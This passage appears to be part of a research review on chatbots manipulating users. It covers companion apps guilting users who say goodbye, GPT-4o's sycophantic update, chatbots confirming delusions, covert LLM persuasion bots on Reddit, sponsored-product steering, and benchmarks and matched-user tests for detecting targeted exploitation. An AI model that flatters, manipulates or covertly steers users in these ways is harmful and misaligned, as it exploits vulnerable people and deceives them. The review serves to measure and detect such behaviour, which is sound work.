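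The experiments also reveal little about long relationships. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some participants again after a month and found that between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained. That is impressive for a conversation of a few minutes, but it doesn't show what repeated contact would do. A companion app that someone talks to every night could influence them by making them dependent or isolated. This would take months, and an ethics committee is unlikely to let researchers cause it on purpose.

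Even with a large experiment, researchers would struggle to detect a model that manipulates only a few people. Suppose 2% of users are gameable, and a model changes all their minds while treating everyone else honestly. In an experiment with two groups of 500, this would raise the share of people who change their minds by at most 2 percentage points, well within the margin of error of about 6 points. Researchers would have to recruit gameable users deliberately. To do that they would need to know who those users are, and these are the people a careful study tries to protect.

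Above all, these experiments cannot show what a deployed model was optimised for. The researchers wrote the hidden goal, so a large effect shows that Gemini or GPT-4o can pursue such a goal, not that Google or OpenAI gave it one. Researchers could get somewhat closer by testing a real product without adding a hidden goal. They could randomly assign volunteers to ask about a loan in either a real budgeting app or a general chatbot from a company that earns nothing from lending, then test whether they know what the loan would cost. If the app's users understood the cost less well and wanted the loan more, that would be evidence that the app misleads people, but it wouldn't show whether the cause was its training, its prompt or carelessness.

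## Observations of chatbots and companion apps in use

Researchers can also study chatbots in the form companies release them. They can talk to the products, read logs of real conversations, or reconstruct events from company statements and leaks. This evidence covers more serious harms than the experiments do, but outsiders rarely see a chatbot's prompt or the reward used to train it.

As of late 2026, no public case proves that a company deliberately trained a chatbot to exploit its users. The best-documented case of a training reward producing unwanted behaviour is the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, which seems to have been unintended.

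### Saying goodbye to a companion app

Companion apps offer chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners. Most earn money from subscriptions, extras or advertising, so they benefit when users stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what happens when a user tries to leave.

In real conversations, users said goodbye 11.5% of the time with Flourish, a wellbeing app, and 23.2% of the time with Cleverbot, a much older chatbot. The share rose above half in some of the longest conversations. An app can therefore often detect when a keen user is about to leave.

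The researchers then audited Flourish and five of the most popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges with the chatbot, and then the researchers sent a preset goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply. They repeated this 200 times for each app, for a total of 1,200 goodbyes. (The abstract calls these "real farewells", although the users were simulated.) Two people classified the replies and agreed almost every time.

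PolyBuzz responded manipulatively to 59% of goodbyes, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.ai to 26.5%, Chai to 13.5% and Flourish to none. The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average without Flourish, and including Flourish would lower it to 31%. The paper's data don't support the claim of "nearly half" in its closing discussion.

De Freitas and colleagues ran experiments on American adults to find out whether such replies work. The abstract mentions four preregistered experiments (ones whose plans were published in advance), but the paper describes three. In the first, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4, sent a goodbye and received one of six replies at random. They could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In the last, 1,137 other people read one of these replies in an imaginary app and rated, among other things, how likely they would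 be to stop using it.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the five apps | Average time in the chat afterwards | Average messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says the chatbot needs the user and will suffer | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |
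| Presses the user for an answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Describes holding the user back physically | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Ignores the goodbye | 3% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used several tactics. The neutral reply was worded more blandly in the last experiment than in the first.

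All five tactics the researchers tested kept people in the chat longer. According to the abstract, manipulative goodbyes increased engagement "by up to 14×", which is accurate for the number of messages sent after a hint such as "before you go, I want to say one more thing". But most people who got the neutral reply sent nothing more, so the multiple is large partly because the baseline was close to zero. The hint kept people in the chat about 80 seconds longer.

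Much of this extra engagement consisted of people trying to leave. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in 75% of them the user said again that they were going. Many were polite, and some reassured the chatbot. Curiosity explained part of the hint's effect. Anger led people to send more messages, usually to complain or to correct the chatbot, but not to stay longer. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the increase. This supports calling the replies manipulative, because people who stay longer without enjoying it more are probably not getting something they wanted.

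A fairer comparison would have included a harmless, honest question, such as "shall I remind you about the dentist tomorrow?" The neutral reply closed the conversation, whereas "one more thing" invites an answer, so some of the extra 80 seconds might come from any reply that leaves the conversation open.

The second experiment, with 1,160 people, compared the hint with a neutral goodbye after chats of five and 15 minutes. The hint worked equally well after both, so it seems to work even without much of a relationship between the user and the chatbot.

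The third measured the risk to the company. People who read the needy reply or the one about physical restraint were more inclined to quit the app, warn others about it and think the company should be liable. The hint had no significant effect on any of these, although people rated it as more manipulative than the neutral reply. The tactic that kept users longest therefore also drew the least backlash, though these participants were only imagining an app. A company that tested different replies and kept the most profitable would probably end up with the hint, and would receive few complaints.

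### Where the companions' tactics could come from

The audit shows that several popular apps use these tactics, but not that anyone trained them to, because De Freitas and colleagues saw only the replies. They leave open whether the behaviour comes from optimisation, from developers' prompts or from a side effect of fine-tuning.

Fiction is another possible source of this behaviour. The researchers talked to popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, and a character written as a jealous boyfriend may grab the user's arm because jealous boyfriends in stories do that. The simulated user, played by GPT-4o, may also have contributed. GPT-4o had instructions to ask follow-up questions and keep the conversation flowing, but the user left abruptly after the fourth exchange, and a person might also reply "You're leaving already?" to that.

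Flourish, which is run by a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras, was not found to manipulate users. This suggests that a company's aims affect how its chatbot behaves. However, Flourish is only one app, and unlike the others, it presents itself as a wellness aid. Among the other five, advertising doesn't predict the rate of manipulation. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried advertisements, and they had the two highest rates and the lowest of the five.

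The mix of tactics also does not fit strong optimisation for time spent after a goodbye. The hint kept people in the experiment more than twice as long as the complaint about leaving too soon, but appeared less than half as often in the apps. This is only weak evidence, because the experiment tested one wording of each tactic on paid strangers, and a companion company may care more about subscriptions than about keeping a user for another two minutes.

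An outsider could learn more by repeating the audit after every update with the same characters and goodbyes. If the most effective tactics gradually replaced the others, optimisation would become a much more plausible explanation. The company could settle the matter faster by running the same characters on a copy of the model saved before it was trained on users' behaviour.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

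Much more is known about the sycophantic GPT-4o update, because OpenAI published two accounts of it and journalists interviewed its staff. Ordinary users noticed the sycophancy, and within a day or two of the release they were posting examples of absurd praise, including a reply that described a café serving soggy cereal as having potential.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), describes how OpenAI chose an update to GPT-4o. Engineers made many versions and kept a handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. OpenAI then gave these to some users and compared the results. According to four employees, users preferred the replies of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it each day.

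The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried HH and thought it felt wrong. One member said it was too eager to prolong the conversation and praised users too much. OpenAI confirms that some expert testers found the behaviour slightly off, but says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss that problem. OpenAI's launch checks included no test for sycophancy, and the company trusted users' ratings over the testers' unease.

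OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. On Sunday night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this was GG, a version from late March. GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described as too sycophantic. The company kept GG because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than the version before it.

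In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Its second, longer account added the detail about thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company also said that ChatGPT's memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee whose reaction appears in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thinks training on thumbs-up data at all is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

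OpenAI's explanation is better evidence about an objective than the companion-app audit because it comes from the developer that chose what to reward, but it is incomplete. OpenAI called it an early assessment and has not published a comparison with a copy of the model trained without the user ratings. The explanation also leaves out that OpenAI chose HH from several candidates partly because people returned to it daily, which is the kind of selection that Meta's predictions of hearts made possible.

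There is no sign that the update singled out particular users, as the models in some training experiments did. It flattered users in general, which may have been far more dangerous for some than for others. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalised and three died, including Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who had begun discussing suicide with the chatbot in March, before the April update. The update alone can't explain these cases, and a collection of cases can't show how many of the people would have become ill anyway.

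OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It also promised to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. In August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back more against delusions. Some users complained that it was cold. Two months later the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. That goal would have strengthened the commercial pressure that had favoured HH, though wanting more users does not imply wanting to exploit them.

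### A week of conversations with Claude

Unusual cases reveal little about how common a problem is. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, and two other institutions therefore analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations from a single week in December 2025. In *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), they looked for three ways in which a conversation might leave people with less control over their own lives:

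- The chatbot could distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion.
- The user could hand moral judgements to the chatbot, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
- The user could hand over personal decisions, for example by sending a partner messages that the chatbot wrote.

One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest for each risk on a scale from "none" to "severe". To protect privacy, the researchers worked from summaries of groups of similar conversations.

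Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these. Moderate or severe cases appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

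When Claude distorted reality, it usually did so by agreeing with the user, and much more rarely by making things up. In some conversations, users believed they were being followed, and Claude told them this was "CONFIRMED" and treated coincidences and technical glitches as proof. Users typically asked for validation, received it and built on it, so the distortion grew as the conversation went on.

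These rates are approximate. The model's rating was reportedly within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale a model could often confuse "mild" with "moderate" and still meet that standard. The categories also cover more than manipulation. Someone who asks for help with every message to a boyfriend may be giving up too much control, but the chatbot is openly doing what they asked. Few conversations contained direct signs of harm. In 0.048% the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% they seemed to have acted against their own values, often saying afterwards that they regretted it. The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret a message may not go back and tell the chatbot.

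Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. The share was well below average only when there were signs that users had acted, or made moral judgements, against their own values.

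This is important evidence for the worry that approval can reward exploitation, because it comes from real users of a leading chatbot. However, people who leave ratings may not be typical, and each rating covers a whole conversation. The data also can't show how the same person would have rated a more honest reply. A user who believes that the neighbours are spying on them might have liked a gentle challenge just as much, although that seems unlikely.

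Anthropic could also test what its own reward signals favour, which outsiders can't do. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit unhealthy replies and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then used a preference model (another name for a reward model) to pick the best reply. If the preference model favoured unhealthy replies, it should have picked them more often as the number of candidates grew. The rate barely changed, so the preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, neither encouraged nor discouraged unhealthy ones.

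That is mildly reassuring about Claude, because raw approval would have pushed towards the harmful replies and Anthropic's scoring did not. But the scoring did not push away from them either, so a model that already had the habit from its pretraining text would have kept it. The researchers tested only one preference model, on artificial prompts, so their results do not show what other companies' rewards encourage.

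In the sample of rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, shortly after new Claude models came out. Sharma and colleagues reasonably decline to attribute the increase to those models. The rise was gradual, and more vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings, or users may have become more willing to talk about their troubles.

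Vulnerable users were more likely to have potentially harmful conversations, and the rate mostly rose with the severity of their difficulties. This looks like the targeting of vulnerable users that some training experiments produced, but it could also arise because people in a crisis ask different questions. Anthropic could distinguish between these explanations with a matched-user test based on real requests.

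### Logs from people who became delusional

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected 391,562 messages from 19 users who said that a chatbot had harmed them. Many of the users came from a support group, and some had already appeared in news reports. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o. The researchers developed 28 labels for what users and chatbots did, and used a Gemini model to apply them. On a sample of 560 messages, its labels matched the majority label from human annotators 78% of the time.

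The logs are extreme. All 19 users came to treat the chatbot as sentient, and the chatbot implied that it was in all but one of the logs and in 21% of its messages. In 37.5% of its messages, it described the user or their ideas as having grand significance, for example by calling a user's thought the start of a multibillion-dollar business.

The paper gives the share of chatbot messages that were sycophantic as more than 80% in one place and more than 70% in another. Both figures include messages that merely summarised what the user had said, as a good listener normally would. The paper is also inconsistent about how often the chatbot encouraged users who expressed violent thoughts, giving 33% in one passage and 17% in another. The lower figure may be a mistake, since 16.7% is also the share of cases in which the chatbot discouraged violence. Only 82 user messages expressed such thoughts,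 but even the lower figure would be alarming. In response to 69 messages about suicide or self-harm, the chatbot discouraged it or suggested outside help 56% of the time, and encouraged or assisted it about 10% of the time.

Moore and colleagues found that conversations went on more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest as after other messages. Claims of sentience also preceded longer conversations. Moore and colleagues suggest that such tactics may be leading to excessive use. But someone who is falling in love with a chatbot will probably both say so and keep talking, whatever it replies. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was about seven times as likely as usual to do the same within three messages. This could be a learned way of holding attention, or the ordinary tendency of language models to continue in the style of the conversation.

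The study shows what severe cases look like but not how common they are, because the researchers selected people who had been harmed and left out logs without signs of delusion. It also lacks a comparison group, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4o told contented users that their ideas were historic just as often. Companies have the data to check this. If the rates were similar, the flattery would be a general habit that harmed only some people, but if GPT-4o mainly flattered people who were losing touch with reality, it would be responding to their weakness, which would be more serious.

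Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that after GPT-5 came out, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users. That would be about 560,000 people. This doesn't show that ChatGPT caused their condition, since many people with psychosis or mania will use a chatbot anyway.

Chatbots newer than GPT-4o also show this behaviour. *DelusionEval* (2026) gave newer chatbots conversation histories from 18 users who had experienced delusional spirals, and found that the chatbots still behaved in many of the same ways. Since models from different training runs share the problem, one company's faulty reward is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

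### Undisclosed bots on Reddit and an altered prompt at xAI

In two cases from 2025, somebody certainly used instructions to steer a chatbot on purpose. Neither case involved a company training its product to exploit customers.

One experiment took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. From November 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 comments there that language models had written. Some were written as if by a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, the researchers first used another model to guess the recipient's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts. The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them, and made it public in April 2025. After an outcry, the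 researchers decided not to publish their results.

A draft of their paper reported that the bots changed people's minds several times as often as human commenters did. It counted "deltas", which forum members award to comments that have changed their view. The members did not know they were in an experiment, which is an advantage over paid surveys. But the humans in the comparison were ordinary commenters, who might have chosen different posts or put in less effort, so the size of the bots' advantage is doubtful. The bots' objective is clear because the researchers had written it down. Inventing a history of sexual abuse to win an argument is manipulation on almost any definition. The most worrying fact for detection is that the bots argued for months in a forum full of practised debaters, and the experiment came to light only through the people who ran it.

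The second case was much easier to spot. On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in response to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI said that someone, whom it didn't name, had made an unauthorised change to the system prompt, instructing Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts, tighten the review of changes and monitor the chatbot around the clock.

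If xAI's account is right, someone planted this objective. It was so clumsy that users exposed it within hours. If the instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa, most people would have taken the reply for Grok's normal answer. The episode shows that one person with access could redirect a widely used chatbot, and that publishing prompts would help outsiders notice, at least when the goal is in the prompt. It does not show whether anyone's beliefs changed.

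### Advertising in chatbots

Advertising gives a company a direct reason to steer its users, and it reached ChatGPT, the largest chatbot, in 2026. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company began showing advertisements on 9 February to American adults on its free and cheapest plans. By August, OpenAI had extended them to the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. OpenAI says that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers cannot see conversations. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company's advertising rules changed four times between March and August, and that they now permit some advertising about health and money, where bad advice can be especially harmful.

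Other companies have made different choices. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) compares their official policies as of May. Anthropic promises that Claude will carry no advertisements and that advertisers will not influence its replies. Meta says it may use people's conversations with its AI to personalise the advertisements they see elsewhere on its platforms. A person who tells Meta's chatbot about their debts might therefore see related advertisements on another Meta platform, and a study of only the chatbot's replies would miss them.

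The comparison also found no publicly documented product that auctions space for sponsored content within the text of an answer. The known advertisements are separate and labelled. Users can see this design choice, which differs greatly from having an assistant quietly recommend whichever lender pays.

Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes the first outside audit of ChatGPT's advertisements. Emma Lurie and three colleagues created 91 simulated accounts and found that those representing people on lower incomes were more likely to see advertisements. This matters because people who are short of money may be easier to exploit. But the finding is about how often advertisements appeared, and is not evidence that ChatGPT's answers had changed.

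Laboratory tests suggest that models would secretly promote products if an operator asked them to. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which most of 23 leading models, when their instructions gently encouraged it, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. The paper also tested short requests that users can make to protect themselves, such as asking for a table of the options. The most effective request cut sponsored recommendations to about a fiftieth of their previous rate in ten open models, and to zero in two from OpenAI. This defence is only partial, because many users won't think to make such a request. In *You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads into its responses*, Tang and Shin (2026) warn that people tend to overlook promotion within a reply, although many participants in their research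 said the chatbot had affected their decisions.

No public evidence shows that a major chatbot secretly promotes products, but researchers have had little opportunity to find any. A single biased recommendation looks like an ordinary opinion, and outsiders don't know who has paid. Because ChatGPT's advertisements are spreading gradually, researchers could check OpenAI's promise by asking the same shopping and borrowing questions every week from free accounts in many countries and recording which companies the answers recommend. If advertisers began to appear more often in the answers after advertising reached a country, while nothing changed in countries still without it, that would cast serious doubt on the promise. Researchers would need to start before advertising launches in a country, so it is too late to run this test in the United States and the five countries added in August.

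## Testing conversations with benchmarks, simulated users and automated judges

Researchers who can't see a company's logs can still produce conversations of their own, thousands at a time. A benchmark does this in a standard way, so that different models face the same situations and receive comparable scores. To test the budgeting assistant like this, an evaluator would typically take five steps:

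1. Write scenarios, each with a user, a problem and sometimes an instruction for the assistant. People usually write a few, then have a language model produce variations and check the results.
2. Give a second language model the part of the user, with a personality and a situation.
3. Let the two models talk for several turns, because some tactics appear only when the user hesitates.
4. Give the transcript to a third model, the LLM judge, with a list of tactics to look for.
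5. Have people label some of the same transcripts, and measure how often they agree with the judge.

### DarkBench and CogManip

The simplest benchmarks have no simulated user. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models with 660 single messages written to draw out six kinds of dark pattern, sending each message to each model once. Three LLM judges labelled the replies, and three people labelled 1,680 examples for comparison. The last column of the table gives Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

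| Category | What the judge looks for | Average rate | Agreement between people and each judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing the meaning of a text while rewriting it | 79% | 0.42–0.56 |
| User retention | Trying to foster a sense of friendship | 77% | 0.62–0.72 |
| Harmful generation | Producing harmful content | 55% | 0.90–0.98 |
| Anthropomorphism | Implying that the chatbot is a person | 35% | 0.64–0.75 |
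| Brand bias | Making its own developer's products look better | 29% | 0.44–0.49 |
| Sycophancy | Bending the truth to reinforce the user's views | 13% | 0.27–0.73 |

Overall rates ran from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. These models are now old, so the ranking is mostly of historical interest, but the definitions still matter. Harmful generation includes writing an essay in favour of starvation diets at the user's request, which is dangerous but doesn't manipulate the user. The messages that test for user retention come from people who want a friend, in one case after an awful day, so a kind reply may count as well as a clingy one. People and automated judges agreed almost perfectly about harmful content, but much less about sneaking and brand bias, which depend more on the user not noticing.

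The scores also depend on the judge. In a second set of labels in the paper's appendix, GPT-4o scores 37% instead of 55% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 16% instead of 30%, though the order of the models is similar. The Gemini judge flagged brand bias in Gemini models less often than the other judges did.

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used all five steps. Its 1,000 scenarios cover emotional support, unclear rules, social controversies, purchases and life plans. GPT-4o played the user in four-turn conversations with each of 13 models. It also judged the conversations, scoring each of 15 strategies from 0 to 10, for a maximum total of 150. The strategies include flattery, false urgency, invented authority, fostering dependency and pretending to be neutral.

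Four models averaged above 30: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2. By one public ranking, they were among the five most capable models in the test. The fifth, GPT-5.4, scored significantly lower, so a very capable model isn't necessarily very manipulative. Two of the crudest strategies, denying the user's experience and defending a claim after the user has refuted it, never appeared in the 13,000 conversations.

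CogManip's scores measure how readily a model exploits people when its operator has more or less invited it to, not what it does by default. Each model's prompt called it a "dialogue-guiding AI", set it a hidden performance target and described the user's weaknesses. The model also had to write out its strategy before each reply.

In another 4,000 conversations, Yue and colleagues also changed the stated objective for two of the models. They instructed the models either to prioritise a particular outcome, such as steering the user to one option or making the user more dependent, or to give objective, complete information and respect the user's autonomy. The table shows how DeepSeek-V3.2's average scores changed on the scale from 0 to 10.

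| Strategy | Told to pursue an outcome | Told to be objective |
|---|---|---|
| Fostering dependency | +0.70 | −1.41 |
| Emotional blackmail | +0.36 | −1.03 |
| Fabrication | −0.47 | −0.60 |
| Invented authority | −0.23 | −0.43 |
| Making false concessions or promises | −0.23 | −0.39 |

The emotional tactics changed with the objective as expected, but fabrication and invented authority oddly became rarer under both sets of instructions. Yue and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek manipulates spontaneously, but the original prompts also contained a hidden target, which makes them a poor baseline for spontaneous behaviour. Telling the model to be objective also raised its score for pretending to be neutral, so the judge may have penalised it for following instructions. With GPT-5.4, neither set of instructions made much difference to how well the simulated user resisted.

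The judge also rated the simulated user's resistance, which fell steeply as manipulation scores rose, with a correlation of −0.89. This is weak evidence of harm because the same judge produced both ratings from the same transcript, and the simulated user was told to waver 30–60% of the time when the assistant targeted a weakness.

### How well judges recognise subtle tactics

To check the judge, Yue and colleagues had 14 people score 1,680 of the conversations, with two people scoring each conversation. After adjusting for how harshly each person scored, they found a correlation of 0.459 between people's scores and the judge's. They call this strong evidence of consistency, but it means that the judge's scores account for only about a fifth of the variation in people's scores. They also instructed the judge to find as many strategies as possible and not to give a zero lightly, and even one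 extra sentence of sympathy could count. The judge could also read the model's private strategy notes, which an outsider testing a commercial chatbot usually couldn't.

Google DeepMind's judge had similar trouble with hard cases, and a study of news articles suggests a reason. *BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, 2026) tested whether six leading models could recognise passages likely to trigger a cognitive bias in the reader. For example, repeating a claim can make it feel true, and readers can accept an expert's title in place of evidence. Two trained annotators marked nine such triggers in 50 articles, and a third person settled the final labels.

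Fettach and De Bie scored the models with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses a trigger or reports one that isn't there. Given ten annotated examples, the models scored between 0.64 and 0.69 at naming which triggers an article contained. The two annotators scored 0.745 when compared with each other. Finding the passages that contained the triggers was much harder, and the best model scored 0.22, compared with 0.50 for the annotators. Even the first result slightly overstates the models' ability, because repetition occurred in 45 of the 50 articles and a model could do well by reporting it everywhere.

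On average, the models reported excessive emphasis on the negative in 39 articles, while the final labels recorded it in 23. Many of the passages they wrongly marked contained a negative word but did not meet the definition. In one article with no triggers, every model flagged a sentence that merely cited a public health agency for a fact. The models had only one-line definitions, whereas the annotators had a full codebook, so better instructions might help. But a judge that reacts to wording will also struggle with chatbots, because many manipulative lines would be honest in other circumstances.

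Smith and colleagues reduced belief change by 78% with an interface called DISARM, which suggests what reliable labels could do. After three replies, a notice warns that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under each suspect reply names the kind of pressure (emotional, cognitive or social). If the user clicks on the reply, the interface highlights the phrase, names the tactic and explains how it may be affecting them and what hidden incentive it may serve. The interface also shows a running count in a summary styled like a nutrition label.

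However, the chatbot chose its tactic before it wrote each reply, and the interface displayed that choice, so DISARM didn't detect any tactics itself. Smith and colleagues had first tried to label 100 replies from the text alone. Two of the researchers agreed only moderately (kappa between 0.35 and 0.49), and an LLM classifier hardly agreed with them at all (0.01 to 0.11). A company that wanted to manipulate its customers would not publish its chatbot's plans, so a version of DISARM for real products would need a far better detector.

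Detecting a tactic in a conversation also does not show that it affected the user. *The Hidden Puppet Master* used GPT-4o to apply nine measures from earlier manipulation and persuasion research to conversations with 1,035 real people. Only one measure, a general rating of how persuasive the chatbot had been, correlated significantly with how far people's beliefs moved, and the correlation was just 0.137.

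### Why average scores miss targeted exploitation

An evaluator who looks only at average scores could miss a model that manipulates just a few people, even with a perfect judge, because those cases barely change the average.

A random sample of conversations may not include any of the people the model targets. If they account for 2% of conversations, the chance that *n* random conversations include none of them is 0.98ⁿ. For at least a 95% chance of including one or more, 0.98ⁿ must be 0.05 or less. This means *n* must be at least ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.98, or about 148.3, so the evaluator needs 149 conversations.

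One example is rarely enough to reveal a pattern, though. About three of the 149 conversations would involve targeted users. If the judge caught all three but also wrongly flagged 2% of the others, a reviewer would have about six flagged transcripts, half of them false alarms, and might not see what the real ones had in common.

Benchmarks don't sample users at random, but they may still fail to show that a model targets particular users. CogManip gives every simulated user a weakness, so it has no secure users for comparison. Many of DarkBench's messages reveal almost nothing about the person writing. The same was true of the quiz questions that failed to expose the model trained to target 2% of its users.

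### A matched-user test

A matched-user test checks directly for targeting by changing only one trait of the user. In the car-repair example, the two users would need the same salary, savings and repair bill. One says that money worries have kept them awake all week, and the other blames a neighbour's dog, so that any difference in the assistant's replies isn't simply a reaction to a longer message or a tired person.

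Other pairs could vary loneliness, trust or age. A lonely user might mention having had nobody to talk to for days, and a trusting one might write "I always do what you suggest". The evaluator should change one trait at a time, because if an old, lonely and trusting user received worse advice, the evaluator couldn't tell which trait was responsible. Expressing each trait in several ways, sometimes in the message and sometimes in a stored note, also helps in case the model is reacting to a particular word.

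Everything else should stay the same, including the version of the model, the system prompt and the date. The user's later messages are the hardest part to control. If a language model improvises them, the two conversations soon diverge, and any difference between them might come from those messages. Scripted messages such as "I'm not sure yet" avoid this but can sound unnatural. A sensible compromise is to use scripts for the main comparison, then check whether the result also holds with improvised messages.

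Chatbots can answer the same message differently each time, so the evaluator needs many pairs of replies. Whoever compares the replies shouldn't know which user received which. A phrase like "I'm sorry you're so worried" would reveal this, so factual questions are better, such as whether the reply states the full cost and whether the deadline is real.

Suppose that an evaluator runs 200 pairs with different repairs, prices and wordings, and gets these made-up results:

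| What the reply does | Calm user | Anxious user |
|---|---|---|
| Expresses sympathy | 12% | 88% |
| Explains in short, simple steps | 20% | 65% |
| States the full cost of the loan | 95% | 42% |
| Mentions the user's savings or paying by instalments | 90% | 35% |
| Gives a false deadline | 2% | 31% |

The assistant gave false deadlines to four of the calm users and 62 of the anxious ones. In three pairs it gave one to both users, in 59 only to the anxious user, in one only to the calm user, and in 137 to neither. The 60 pairs in which the two users were treated differently are the informative ones. If anxiety made no difference, about 30 should go each way, and a split of 59 to one would almost never happen by chance. (Statisticians call this comparison McNemar's test.)

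An average across all users would barely show the same behaviour. If 2% of real users were as anxious as this, the overall rate of false deadlines would be about 2.6%, compared with 2% if the model treated everyone like the calm users.

### Separating exploitation from suitable tailoring

The first two rows of the table are no cause for concern, because a good adviser would also be kinder to someone who is worried and keep the explanation short. The other three rows are concerning because anxiety doesn't change what the loan costs or when the offer ends, so it can't justify hiding the price or inventing a deadline. Someone who is close to retirement or has no savings may need different advice about borrowing, so a test of money *worries* should keep the users' actual finances the same.

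The evaluator can also check who benefits. If the assistant gives anxious users false deadlines for loans that earn the company a commission, but not for a savings account that earns it nothing, a clumsy attempt to help would be an unlikely explanation. If it pressures them about every product, it may just respond badly to anxious people, which is still harmful but suggests a different cause.

Another useful variation is to have both users say exactly what they want, such as to pay as little as possible in total. The assistant then does not need to guess their preferences, so any difference between the replies that works against the stated aim is much more suspicious. If it is still unclear whether a difference is helpful, the evaluator could show both replies to real people who are anxious about money and ask which they would rather have received.

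In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) ran a large test of this kind with 32 invented users, all called Alex. The users covered every combination of five traits: rich or poor, senior or junior at work, healthy or chronically ill, settled or going through upheaval, and living in a wealthy or poor area. Each Alex made the same request for a flight, health insurance or a doctoral programme. Each of thirteen models could consult Alex's profile or emails before recommending five options from a fixed list of 200.

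Eight models recommended more expensive options to richer users in every area where their results were usable. The gap was largest for Claude Opus 4.8, at $198 for flights and $284 a month for insurance. Richer users may want better options, such as a better seat on a flight, so the researchers also had users ask for the cheapest option. The gap for flights then shrank to about $20 for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5, which suggests that their earlier recommendations mostly reflected assumptions about users' tastes. Gemini 2.5 Flash still recommended flights that cost $336 on average to rich users and $128 to poor ones. Different tastes don't justify this gap, since both groups had asked for the cheapest flight, and the models' replies rarely disclosed that the recommendations depended on anything other than price.

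The researchers also identified the cue by withholding one kind of information at a time. Hiding Alex's finances almost closed the gap for flights. Hiding Alex's job, health, recent upheavals or neighbourhood usually left the gap in place, and sometimes widened it.

None of these models had a commission to earn or instructions to sell expensive tickets. So if a model treats matched users differently and ignores their requests, that doesn't prove anyone optimised it to.

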